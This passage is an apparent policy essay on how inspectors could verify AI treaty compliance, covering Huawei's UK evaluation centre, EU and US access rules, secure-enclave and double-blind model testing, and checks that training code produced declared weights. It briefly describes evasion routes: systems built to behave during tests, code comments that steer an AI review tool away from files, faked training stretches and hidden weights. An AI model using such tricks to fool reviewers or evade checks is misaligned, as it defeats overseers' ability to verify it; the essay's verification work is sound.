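| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance and limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds | No overall improvement in software quality |

Huawei promised that from December 2020 every official release for British carriers would meet the standard. In its previous assessment, NCSC had doubted that the progress would last, because Huawei was treating binary equivalence as a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of how it built software.

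The Strategist, an Australian commentary site, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. This is partly right. If the engineers found a flaw in the code they received, the shipped program probably had it too, since both came from the same company. But if they found no flaws, they still couldn't be confident that the shipped program had none. A treaty inspector who found nothing wrong would have the same problem, although matching training code to a model is a different task from matching source code to a compiled program.

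### Huawei's answer and the doubts about independence

Huawei accepted much of the criticism. A spokesman told Computer Weekly in 2018 that the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to fixing the problems. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The board welcomed the money but called it an initial budget for activities that Huawei hadn't yet specified.

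Huawei also used the reports to defend itself. Its chairman at the time, Guo Ping, claimed that the 2019 report showed there were no backdoors in its equipment (Huawei, 2019). This went further than the evidence, because NCSC had said only that it didn't blame the Chinese state for the defects found so far, and the centre still couldn't confirm which code most of the equipment was running. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* made the more reasonable argument that finding problems showed the arrangement was working, and NCSC agreed.

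Parliament's worry about a company-funded centre proved only partly justified. Engineers paid by Huawei reported hundreds of flaws in its products, and the Huawei executives on the board agreed to reports that badly damaged the company's reputation. GCHQ employees would probably not have been much harsher.

But Huawei could still affect the inspection through what it supplied. The missing source code did more damage than any known pressure on the staff. In 2020 Huawei was late with six of the nine hardware items the centre requested, though the board was satisfied that this didn't delay the work. In the same year, a contractual matter limited which products NCSC could choose to examine, and the board responded that NCSC must be free to decide this alone. Changing the inspectors' employer would not have solved any of these problems.

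### Access to code in return for access to a market

Huawei is the one company here that opened its code to a foreign state, and it did so without a court order. Britain couldn't force a Shenzhen company to hand over its source code, but it could make it hard for Huawei to sell to British phone networks. Fortune (2019) reported that Huawei agreed to the centre while facing concerns about its equipment in Britain. The NCSC called the centre a fundamental part of the arrangements for managing the risk from that equipment.

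In January 2020, the government advised phone companies to use equipment from high-risk suppliers only if NCSC had designed a plan to manage the risk, and Huawei's plan depended on the centre. Huawei therefore seems to have consented mostly to keep its access to the British market. It also stood to gain in other countries. Its equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013, and Guo cited the toughness of British oversight when he defended the company in 2019.

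That bargain weakened during 2020. In May the US tightened its trade restrictions on Huawei, and NCSC concluded that it would no longer be able to provide enough assurance about some products. On July 14 the British government announced that phone companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027. NCSC also advised them to stop buying certain products. The oversight board expected the companies to send the centre far fewer new products.

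The US restrictions sometimes delayed the tools and equipment the inspectors needed, because their centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on an American trade blacklist. On November 1, 2020, Huawei and NCSC moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which wasn't on the list, though Huawei's Chinese parent company still owned it indirectly. An international inspectorate housed inside a developer could face similar delays if a government imposed sanctions on that developer.

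Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, the official British company record, gives the new company's address as an office park in Banbury. The company was still making routine filings in December 2025, according to *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* on CorpSignals, a site that collects such records. These filings show that the company still exists, but they are little evidence of how much code its staff examine.

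### Who stays, who pays

| | Microsoft | Google | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Court judgment that Microsoft accepted | Court judgment after Google lost at trial | Agreement with the British government |
| Repeat access | Office on campus for more than eight years | Six-year term | Permanent centre from 2010, with regular evaluations |
| Inspectors | Three experts and any staff they hired | Committee members with no recent work for Google or its rivals | Security-cleared Huawei employees |

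Microsoft and Huawei both paid for their own inspections, which makes sense because the public shouldn't have to pay to inspect a rich company. But the company could use its money to influence or slow down the work. Microsoft could challenge the committee's fees, but it had to persuade a judge that they were unreasonable, and it usually had to pay the committee's legal costs even if it won.

Huawei agreed a budget with the centre each year. The auditors found no evidence in 2017 that Huawei had restricted spending, but the centre had no comparable right to take a dispute to a judge. Microsoft's arrangement seems safer for a treaty body, because a developer that wanted to cut the inspectors' budget would have to justify the cut to a third party.

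The staffing rules also guarded against different risks. Security clearance can help to exclude a spy, but it doesn't prevent an honest engineer from taking a job with a competitor. Microsoft's two-year ban addressed the second risk, but it also excluded anyone who wanted to return to the industry soon. AI inspectors would probably need both a clearance and a ban, and a treaty body might have to pay them during the two years when they couldn't work for a developer.

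## Legal powers and proposals to inspect AI code and weights

Judges and officials wrote the rules for inspecting Microsoft, Google and Huawei one company at a time. Lawmakers are now writing general powers to inspect AI developers. The EU already has such powers, and since August 2026 it has had detailed rules for using them on source code and model weights. Comparable US federal powers exist only in bills and drafts. These texts are mostly clear about what a developer must open to inspection, but much vaguer about where inspectors would work, what computer they would use and what notes they could take.

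### Source code as a last resort

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of agency that checks product safety, enforce those requirements. The European Commission's *Article 74* page explains that these authorities can see source code only under specific conditions.

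The source-code clause, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires an authority to make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The clause doesn't mention weights.

Testing a system before requesting its code makes sense when the developer has made an honest mistake, since tests will often find the mistake without exposing any secrets. It works less well against a system built to behave during tests, because the authority would have to explain why it needed the code of a product that had passed them.

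The power will have little use for a while anyway. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, the National Law Review reported.

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who enforces it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules do not settle whether an official may read code at home on a laptop.

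The only rule in Article 78 of the EU AI Act on where documents must be kept and who may see them protects public authorities. When police or immigration authorities develop certain high-risk systems themselves, the technical documents stay on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see them.

The same article lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. A treaty body isn't a foreign regulator, so it would probably need its own agreement to receive anything the EU had found.

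### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Article 92 covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer hasn't provided enough information. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

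Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so this power is closer to international inspection than anything else now in force. The European Commission's detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The regulation explicitly includes model weights. The Commission may also ask for access to the computers that host the model, or for permission to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. Its officials can get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation.

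In each request, the Commission has to specify the components it wants, the technical means and conditions of access, and a deadline. One request could require a standalone computer in a locked room, and another a remote login from Brussels. Setting the conditions case by case gives the Commission flexibility, but developers can't know in advance how well it will protect their weights.

Some of the rules would have helped the newspapers that sued OpenAI. The Commission can set minimum speeds for the system it tests, including how many queries the system must handle in a given time. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously obstruct the evaluation. The newspapers had a single week of free searches, with no published guarantee of this kind.

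The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This solves a problem from patent cases, where reviewers didn't want the other side to learn what they were searching for. But the logs might be the only evidence if an evaluator copied something. It would be safer for a neutral administrator to keep them and open them only if someone alleged a leak.

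### Who may examine a model, and who may read the file

When the Commission chooses an expert, it considers whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with any AI developer, or has had contracts with one over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and maintain good information security throughout the appointment.

A developer may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The companies that kept Ben Zhao away from their image generators would have found it much harder to exclude him under this rule. Zhao didn't have to work for a competitor to count as a risk in California, whereas the EU's independence test concerns ties to developers. The companies could still have questioned his objectivity,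 which is another of the criteria.

The regulation's most detailed viewing rules cover access to the Commission's evidence. If the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the Act and plans to fine it, the developer has a right to see that evidence. Because some of it may come from competitors, the Commission lets a few outside advisers read the documents under terms much like those of the data rooms and confidentiality rings in merger cases.

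| | Experts examining the model for the Commission | Advisers reading the file for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People independent of AI developers | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
| Where they look | Depends on the Commission's request | Online or at the Commission's offices |
| Limits on the information | Secrecy and information security | Secrecy, and use only in this case or related AI Act cases |
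| Later jobs | No specific rule | Must report a job with the developer or a competitor for three years after the investigation |

The advisers face clearer rules than the experts, although the experts may see the weights of an unreleased model. EU law requires the experts to keep professional secrets even after their work ends, but an expert who used a training method in a later job could argue that they had disclosed nothing. The regulation has no waiting period like the two-year job ban for Microsoft's inspectors. Even the advisers only have to report a new job and confirm that they no longer have the documents.

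The rule on how advisers may use documents would be worth copying in a treaty. It limits which later proceedings the documents can be used in, which avoids a dispute like the one between the music publishers and Anthropic. Evidence from one AI Act case can support a related AI Act case, but not a commercial lawsuit.

The regulation does less to keep code in one place. A developer that submits source code in its own defense must send it to the Commission digitally with an electronic signature, or may use registered mail if that is impossible. In most American review rooms, the company keeps the complete code on a computer in a room it has agreed to.

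### The source-code clause in North American trade

Trade agreements can restrict governments' power to demand code. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) limits when the three governments can require access to source code as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using software. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) explains that a regulator or court may still obtain code for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorized disclosure.

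The clause protects companies from governments that might demand code as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to a local competitor. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argues that such limits could be disastrous for efforts to regulate the technology industry. The exception partly addresses that criticism, because a regulator with a particular suspicion can still get the code. A regulator that wanted to examine every new model before release would have a weaker case for getting it.

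Britain, for example, made inspection a condition of selling Huawei equipment there, and didn't need to suspect a particular violation first. If one USMCA country imposed that condition on a company from another, the company could argue that the clause prohibits it.

The agreement doesn't define the safeguards. A review room would presumably be enough, and a simple promise of secrecy might be too. The clause also doesn't clearly cover weights, because they are numbers rather than source code. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, from the trade-compliance association ICPA, lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result of the agreement's current review, but this is speculation rather than a published government proposal.

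A developer might invoke a trade agreement to challenge an inspection that its own government had accepted. Countries that join an AI treaty could avoid this by stating that the treaty's inspections fall within exceptions of this kind.

### A Senate bill that would make developers hand over everything

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate on September 29, 2025. It would create a Department of Energy program to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for risks such as loss of control and use by foreign adversaries.

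A developer would have to provide whatever the energy secretary needed for the program, including the system's code, training data, weights, and detailed information about its design and training. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million for a developer that refused for a year. A rich company might pay that to protect its best secrets, but it would also have to keep the system off the market.

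The bill has no rules on who in the department could see these materials, whether they could make copies, or when they would have to return them. It does provide for classified testing, and officials who handle classified work need clearance. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets they learn on the job. But the bill doesn't restrict the jobs they may take later.

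Because the senators' bill uses the word "provide," the government could ask for the materials themselves, not just a look at them. The department might soon hold the weights of several competing developers, and that collection would be an obvious target for spies. The department could still inspect weights at the developer's offices, but the bill wouldn't require it to.

A Canadian developer might also object under the trade agreement, because the bill would make access to code a condition of releasing a product in the United States. The department could answer that testing a particular system is a specific examination. That answer would be stronger if the bill included the safeguards the trade clause requires.

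### Licensed verifiers, with the viewing rules to come later

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, relies on private inspectors. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The strictest duties would fall on developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier would have access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The summary doesn't specify whether these include training code or weights.

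Access "at any time" goes well beyond the opening hours of a patent review room and resembles the access Microsoft's technical committee had. A developer should find it harder to prepare a sanitized version of its records before a visit. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could temporarily restrict the model.

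The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves the handling of secrets to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, this official would have to write rules for submitting reports securely, processing sensitive information and protecting trade secrets. The public could comment on a draft first, and developers and verifiers would probably argue then over review rooms, inspection tools and copies, as the two sides in patent suits do now.

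Delegating the details is reasonable, since Congress can't easily revise a law each time developers change how they train models. But six months is a short time to write rules for secrets this valuable, and the bill gives the official little guidance about them.

Verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, report where their money comes from, and list the subcontractors they planned to use. Subcontractors could supply rare skills, but each would add people who might see a developer's secrets. The law would require audits of the verifiers' staff for conflicts of interest. A strict test of independence, however, could exclude many of the people who know how training works.

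A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved failed to meet the required standard of risk control. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer ignored. Because verifiers could be penalized for problems they missed, they have a strong reason to refuse terms like those Cybergenetics offered for its DNA program.

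The bill would also let the Under Secretary set standards for justifying redactions in reports. METR had no such protection when it agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from its November assessment.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's account, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided that the payment didn't depend on the results.

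Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The risk is greater when the material is secret, because the customer would also control access to the evidence. An evaluator that asked to run the code or see the weights might lose the contract to one that accepted a presentation instead.

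Hashim also reported that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators under the draft. The department would therefore struggle to impose minimum viewing terms, and most details would depend on contracts between evaluators and developers. The draft fits poorly with Anthropic's own earlier position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators have sufficient access to models.

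Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on developers' security. Anthropic defended it as an incomplete translation of its existing policy ideas. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying the draft left out some things Anthropic would ultimately want. Some of Amodei's newer ideas weren't yet ready to become legislation. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after critics attacked it, though the promise mainly concerned the draft's effect on state laws.

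### What employee-like access would mean

Amodei's November outline for legislation includes evaluators inside developers' offices, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and measures to control the field's pace. Amodei's standard of "employee-like access" for the evaluators is similar to the one in the EU regulation.

The standard of employee-like access doesn't specify which employee's access the inspector should have. A safety researcher may be able to query a new model but not download its weights. An engineer on the training team may see the code, while only a few administrators can copy the finished model. A law that promised employee-like access without naming a role would leave the developer and the inspector to argue about it when the inspection began.

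Access of this kind also differs sharply from access in a review room. Employees hear colleagues complain about a failed experiment, read internal messages and know whom to ask about a strange line of code. An inspector with the same access would have a much better chance of discovering an undeclared training run, but would also learn many short, valuable ideas unrelated to compliance.

A developer might accept that risk with evaluators from a local nonprofit, whose later careers it could follow, but it would be far less willing to give the same freedom to an inspector from a rival state. Amodei treats coordination between the United States and China as a separate step, alongside continued export controls, and the outline doesn't propose Chinese evaluators in American companies.

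### Treaty proposals that show inspectors less

Several treaty proposals would limit human access to AI secrets as far as possible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of these at once, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

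The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would limit the size of training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. Measuring computation reveals much less about a developer's methods than reading its code does. But the draft would also ban some kinds of research, and inspectors couldn't enforce that ban by counting chips, because they would need to know what researchers were working on.

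Researchers at the same institute had earlier considered a trusted data center, which resembles a clean team with a machine in place of the people. The machine can be wiped afterward, whereas a consultant remembers what they saw and may later work for a competitor.

Both sides would still have to trust the machine. They could publish the checking program for each other's engineers to read, since it needn't contain any training secrets. Inspectors could then test for binary equivalence, as Huawei's evaluators did. Checking the hardware would be harder, because either side might have tampered with a chip before it arrived.

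The governments would have to work on verification measures before they needed them. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare these measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical skills together.

Inspectors would need to examine training code even if they could repeat the run in a trusted data center, because repeating it can't reveal that the program loads hidden weights. They might need to read only the parts of the program that can change the weights, which would expose fewer secrets than a full review. They would still need a way to confirm that no other part can change them.

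## Testing the viewing rules on training code and model weights

Inspectors who must read a developer's code and test its model could start from the rules of a patent review room. Some of those rules work only for code, and others only for weights. A hypothetical inspection, with illustrative figures, can show which.

A treaty caps any single training run at 10²⁶ operations. Heron, an AI developer, declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵, just under the cap. It says the model has a trillion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives Heron's figure. Five inspectors, two of them from a rival state, arrive to check the declaration.

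They want to know whether Heron's code really trains a model of that size on that much data, and whether the weights Heron shows them came from this run rather than a longer, undeclared one.

| | Heron's training code | Heron's model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500,000 lines, about 20 megabytes | A trillion numbers at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes |
| On paper | 10,000 pages of 50 lines | Some 670 million pages of 3,000 characters |
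| Time to read | 2,500 hours at 200 lines an hour | Reading them is pointless |
| What 250 pages hold | 12,500 lines, or 2.5 percent | 375,000 numbers, or one in 2.7 million |
| What a visitor could remember | Some of the best ideas | Almost nothing |

### What a locked room can stop

A standalone computer suits the code fairly well. All 500,000 lines fit on a laptop, where the inspectors can read and search them. They can't run the program as Heron did, because that takes thousands of chips, but they could use it to train a tiny model on one graphics card and watch how the weights change. This would expose a program that always overwrites the weights with hidden ones, but not one that does so only when training a full-size model.

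Inspecting the weights requires a server cluster with no outside connection instead of a standalone computer. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and Heron's weights alone would fill the memory of 25 of them. The people who know how to keep the cluster running work for Heron, so the inspectors would depend on the company they are inspecting. The newspapers that searched OpenAI's data in the sandbox had the same problem.

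A ban on copying does little to protect the secrets in training code. Say Heron's most valuable discovery is that a model learns faster if it sees the hardest tenth of its data twice, near the end of training. That idea fits in one sentence, so an inspector who reads the relevant file can remember it without a camera or a notebook.

Nobody can memorize model weights, so the most important rule for protecting them is the ban on connecting storage devices. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and nobody should be able to plug one in. If only one megabyte may leave the room per visit, which is plenty for a table of test scores, taking out a 2-terabyte file of weights would require two million visits.

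Page limits are less useful. The lines that overwrite the weights might fill a single page, so the 250 pages that some judges allow would probably hold enough evidence, but they could also hold Heron's discovery. For weights, the rule has to limit the number of bytes and specify which results may leave. Someone also has to check each report for secrets, as lawyers do for a clean team.

### Who reads the code, and where they work next

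The locked room can't protect an idea, so the choice of reviewers matters most for the code. Heron's best protection is probably a two-year ban on reviewers training models, similar to the ban on patent work, as long as Heron can't also use the reasoning of the Zhao order to reject everyone qualified.

The inspectors could divide the code so that each reads 100,000 lines and nobody sees the whole pipeline. This would make it harder to reconstruct Heron's methods as a system, but an inspector could still learn a short idea from the part they read. The inspectors might also all miss a trick spread over two parts, so one inspector with no prospect of returning to the industry should probably see everything.

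The inspectors who test the weights can be a separate group with looser employment restrictions if they see only scores. In this testing, the administrators with access to the machines need the most careful vetting.

A use restriction is hard to enforce on code that someone remembers but easier to enforce on test results, because they are documents. Restricting their use is necessary because a rival's military would be interested in the model's score for finding software flaws, even though the score reveals nothing about how Heron trained the model.

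### AI tools inside the room

Five inspectors would need about three months to read Heron's code, by which time Heron might have finished another model. An AI model could read it within a day and flag the parts that can change the weights. If those came to 20,000 lines, the inspectors could read them in 100 hours.

American lawyers have been fighting over the use of generative AI tools, though mostly on ordinary documents. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counted at least five federal district courts that issued or analyzed limits on these tools between 2025 and early 2026. Judges worry that the company behind a public chatbot may keep what users enter, train on it or share it.

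In Morgan v. V2X, a Colorado case, both sides appeared to be using AI and disagreed about what they could do with confidential material, according to Midpage's *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. On March 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell conditionally allowed AI tools. The provider may not train on what users enter, must limit what it discloses to others and must be able to delete everything on request, Bloomberg Government reported.

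Five days earlier, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell had gone further in Jeffries v. Harcros, a Kansas case that Cimplifi's *Stepping Up to the Plate* describes. The protective order already kept confidential papers out of public AI tools. According to the New York Law Journal, the defendants called AI in litigation a "paradigm shift" and wanted to extend the ban to everything the parties exchanged. Mitchell agreed, partly because people hand over documents more readily if they know the documents won't end up in a chatbot.

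Other judges have declined to change their standard terms. EDRM (2026) reports a case in which the plaintiffs asked for four changes to a court's model order for patents and trade secrets. The judge refused, treating the model order as presumptively reasonable. In a separate standing order, the same judge warns that the owner of a public AI tool may retain what people put into it.

Running a model on an offline computer avoids this worry because the model can't send anything to its maker. Software Litigation Consulting, the website of a source-code examiner, describes a program called CodeExam that takes search terms from a patent claim and assesses whether the claim applies to chosen parts of the code. The legal-services company UnitedLex says AI review of code in patent cases is still emerging, and attributes this to a lack of infrastructure rather than interest.

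Heron's inspection would raise problems that the document cases don't. CodeExam's developer has had good results with Qwen 2.5 Coder, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American AI developer might not want Qwen on a computer with its code, and a Chinese one might object to an American model. Heron shouldn't supply the tool, because it could choose one that overlooks what it wants to hide. Both sides could agree on a public model and compare checksums to confirm that nobody has changed it.

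Heron could also try to fool a tool that hasn't been tampered with, for example with code comments that steer it away from a file. The inspectors should therefore first test the tool on sample programs containing known tricks, and read some of the code it doesn't flag themselves.

The tool could also make leaks worse. A person who reads for months may still miss Heron's best idea, but an AI model could explain the entire training method in ten clear pages. The inspectors need a tool that answers narrow questions, such as which lines can write to the weights, and refuses to explain why Heron's method works. Heron could then wipe the computer under supervision, but it couldn't erase what a human inspector remembers.

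Heron would want to know what the inspectors had asked. The Colorado ruling offers a sensible compromise. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the judge protected a litigant's use of AI in preparing the case but not the name of the tool. Heron could likewise approve the inspectors' tool without seeing their questions.

### Testing a model that nobody can see

The inspectors have to run the model to learn anything from the weights. They might give it difficult problems and check whether its scores are plausible for a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Very high scores would justify a closer look, because they would suggest extra training that Heron didn't declare. They wouldn't prove a violation, because they could also come from better algorithms.

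Heron doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the inspectors don't want Heron to see their questions, because Heron could then train the model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) objects that many proposals for secure testing protect only the developer and let it see or approve the whole test.

Engineers have tried to protect both sides with secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a computer's chips. The hardware encrypts an enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip also uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software it is running, and an outsider can check this signature before sending anything in.

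The nonprofit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a rehearsal that used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of Anthropic's secret one, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's own.

Each side first published a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both sides then approved the test, and an enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and sent the result to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes, almost all of it spent writing and approving the test, even with everybody on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds.

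The evaluators could see GPT-2's architecture, or how its parts fit together. This was harmless because GPT-2 is public, but Heron's architecture could be one of its most valuable secrets. The engineers also warned that larger clusters might leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) built a similar prototype around Meta's Llama 3.1. It also adds a public registry of signed results, so that users can later check that they are talking to the model that passed. A treaty body could use the same idea to confirm that Heron released the model the inspectors had tested.

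The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or letting Google see their questions. The testers were AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used questions on weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's answers either.

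Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure.

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to turn the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Both sides check the signed hash to confirm which software is running.
3. Each side uploads its secret material and the code that handles it. It can black out parts of the code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
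4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

Step 3 matters most for Heron. Elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, aren't secret, but the way a developer combines them can be. If the enclave can guarantee that the hidden lines contain only such operations, the inspectors know that those lines can't leak their questions and don't need to read them.

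Google couldn't fully meet that condition. Gemini relies on some proprietary functions, and replacing them with public ones would have been too much work for the project, so the testers couldn't check all the code. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running, so the testers had to trust Google.

AVERI could reasonably accept these gaps, but a rival state probably couldn't. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chipmaker don't work together against them. The trial ran on Google's cloud with chips designed by Intel and NVIDIA, so Chinese inspectors would have to trust three American companies to resist pressure from their own government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into AI chips.

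The trial also used a single H100. Heron's model would need at least 25, with encrypted connections between them, and Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next step. They found that the technology barely slowed the computation. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review, which would surely take longer between hostile governments.

All these trials depended on willing developers. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly refused to let the UK institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, though it had allowed similar American organizations to do so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A treaty would have to make the test compulsory and specify who supplies the enclave.

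### Did this code produce these weights?

Heron's inspectors have now read the code and tested the model, but they still don't know whether the code produced the model. A test of binary equivalence won't work, because two valid runs of the same code that start from different random numbers end with different weights. A full repeat would also take another 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SciCheck* that rerunning a few training steps from the same saved weights, with the same data in the same order, gives the same result apart from small rounding differences. Their method makes it hard for the trainer to prepare only the stretches of training that someone will check.

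Heron would save checkpoints throughout the run and send the inspectors a hash of all the files before they chose any stretches, so that it couldn't change the files later. The inspectors would then rerun some randomly chosen stretches. For each one, they would compare the distance between their result and the saved checkpoint with the distance the weights had moved during that stretch.

If Heron faked a share *s* of the stretches and the inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. With a tenth of the run faked, 44 checks give a 99 percent chance. With a hundredth faked, 44 checks give a 36 percent chance, and the inspectors would need about 460 to reach 99 percent.

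If Heron divides its run into 1,000 stretches, checking 44 of them takes 4.4 percent of the computation used in the original training, and checking 460 takes nearly half. With 10,000 shorter stretches, 44 checks would take less than half a percent, but Heron would have to keep about 20,000 terabytes of weights instead of 2,000, plus the working numbers that the training program carries from step to step. Longer stretches need less storage but give rounding differences more time to grow.

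A cheater might need to fake only one stretch of training, by swapping in weights from a longer, secret run. Random checks would probably miss it. But the inspectors could measure how far the weights moved in every stretch without repeating any training, and check the stretches with the largest changes first.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on 2,700 honest and dishonest training runs. It caught most of the cheating and wrongly rejected at most 4.4 percent of the honest runs. But the networks had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and Heron's trillion-parameter model is at least two million times larger. Part of the method also compares a run's statistics with those of a reference run that the checker trains independently. Heron's inspectors couldn't afford a reference run, and a treaty body that enforces a cap on training would have trouble justifying one that large.

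These tests relied mostly on the repeated stretches. The statistics could reveal heavy tampering with the training, but not a faked run that copied genuine statistics, so an inspector who reads only Heron's training logs could be looking at a forgery.

Partial retraining isn't enough on its own either, because it would miss a program that loads hidden weights. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research in which cheaters created records that passed an earlier version of this check, using fewer resources than honest training takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists testing for code and data designed to fool partial retraining among the unsolved research problems.

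So the inspectors need evidence that no other history could have led to the same weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests testing how well each checkpoint has memorized its most recent training data. If Heron trained the model as declared, a checkpoint should do slightly better on that data than on similar data not yet used in training. Forging this pattern for every checkpoint would be hard without doing much of the training.

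The same report proposes that AI chips occasionally record a signed hash of the weights in their memory. The inspectors could compare these hashes with Heron's checkpoints, and a hash that matched none of them would suggest another run. The report estimates that this is one to five years away.

To help check compliance with the treaty's cap, the inspectors can count the operations in the stretches of training they repeat and use that count to estimate the total. They should also check that the first checkpoint contains only fresh random numbers, because Heron could otherwise start from a model it had already trained in secret. They would still have to find out what Heron's other chips were doing during those months, perhaps from the data centers' power use.

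### Punishing an inspector who has gone home

Eighteen months after the visit, a laboratory in the rival state starts showing its models the hardest tenth of their data twice. Heron suspects one of the inspectors. In a US lawsuit, Heron could ask the judge to hold an expert who leaked its secrets in contempt. But treaty inspectors often have immunity from the courts of the countries they visit, so that a government can't arrest them for an unwelcome finding.

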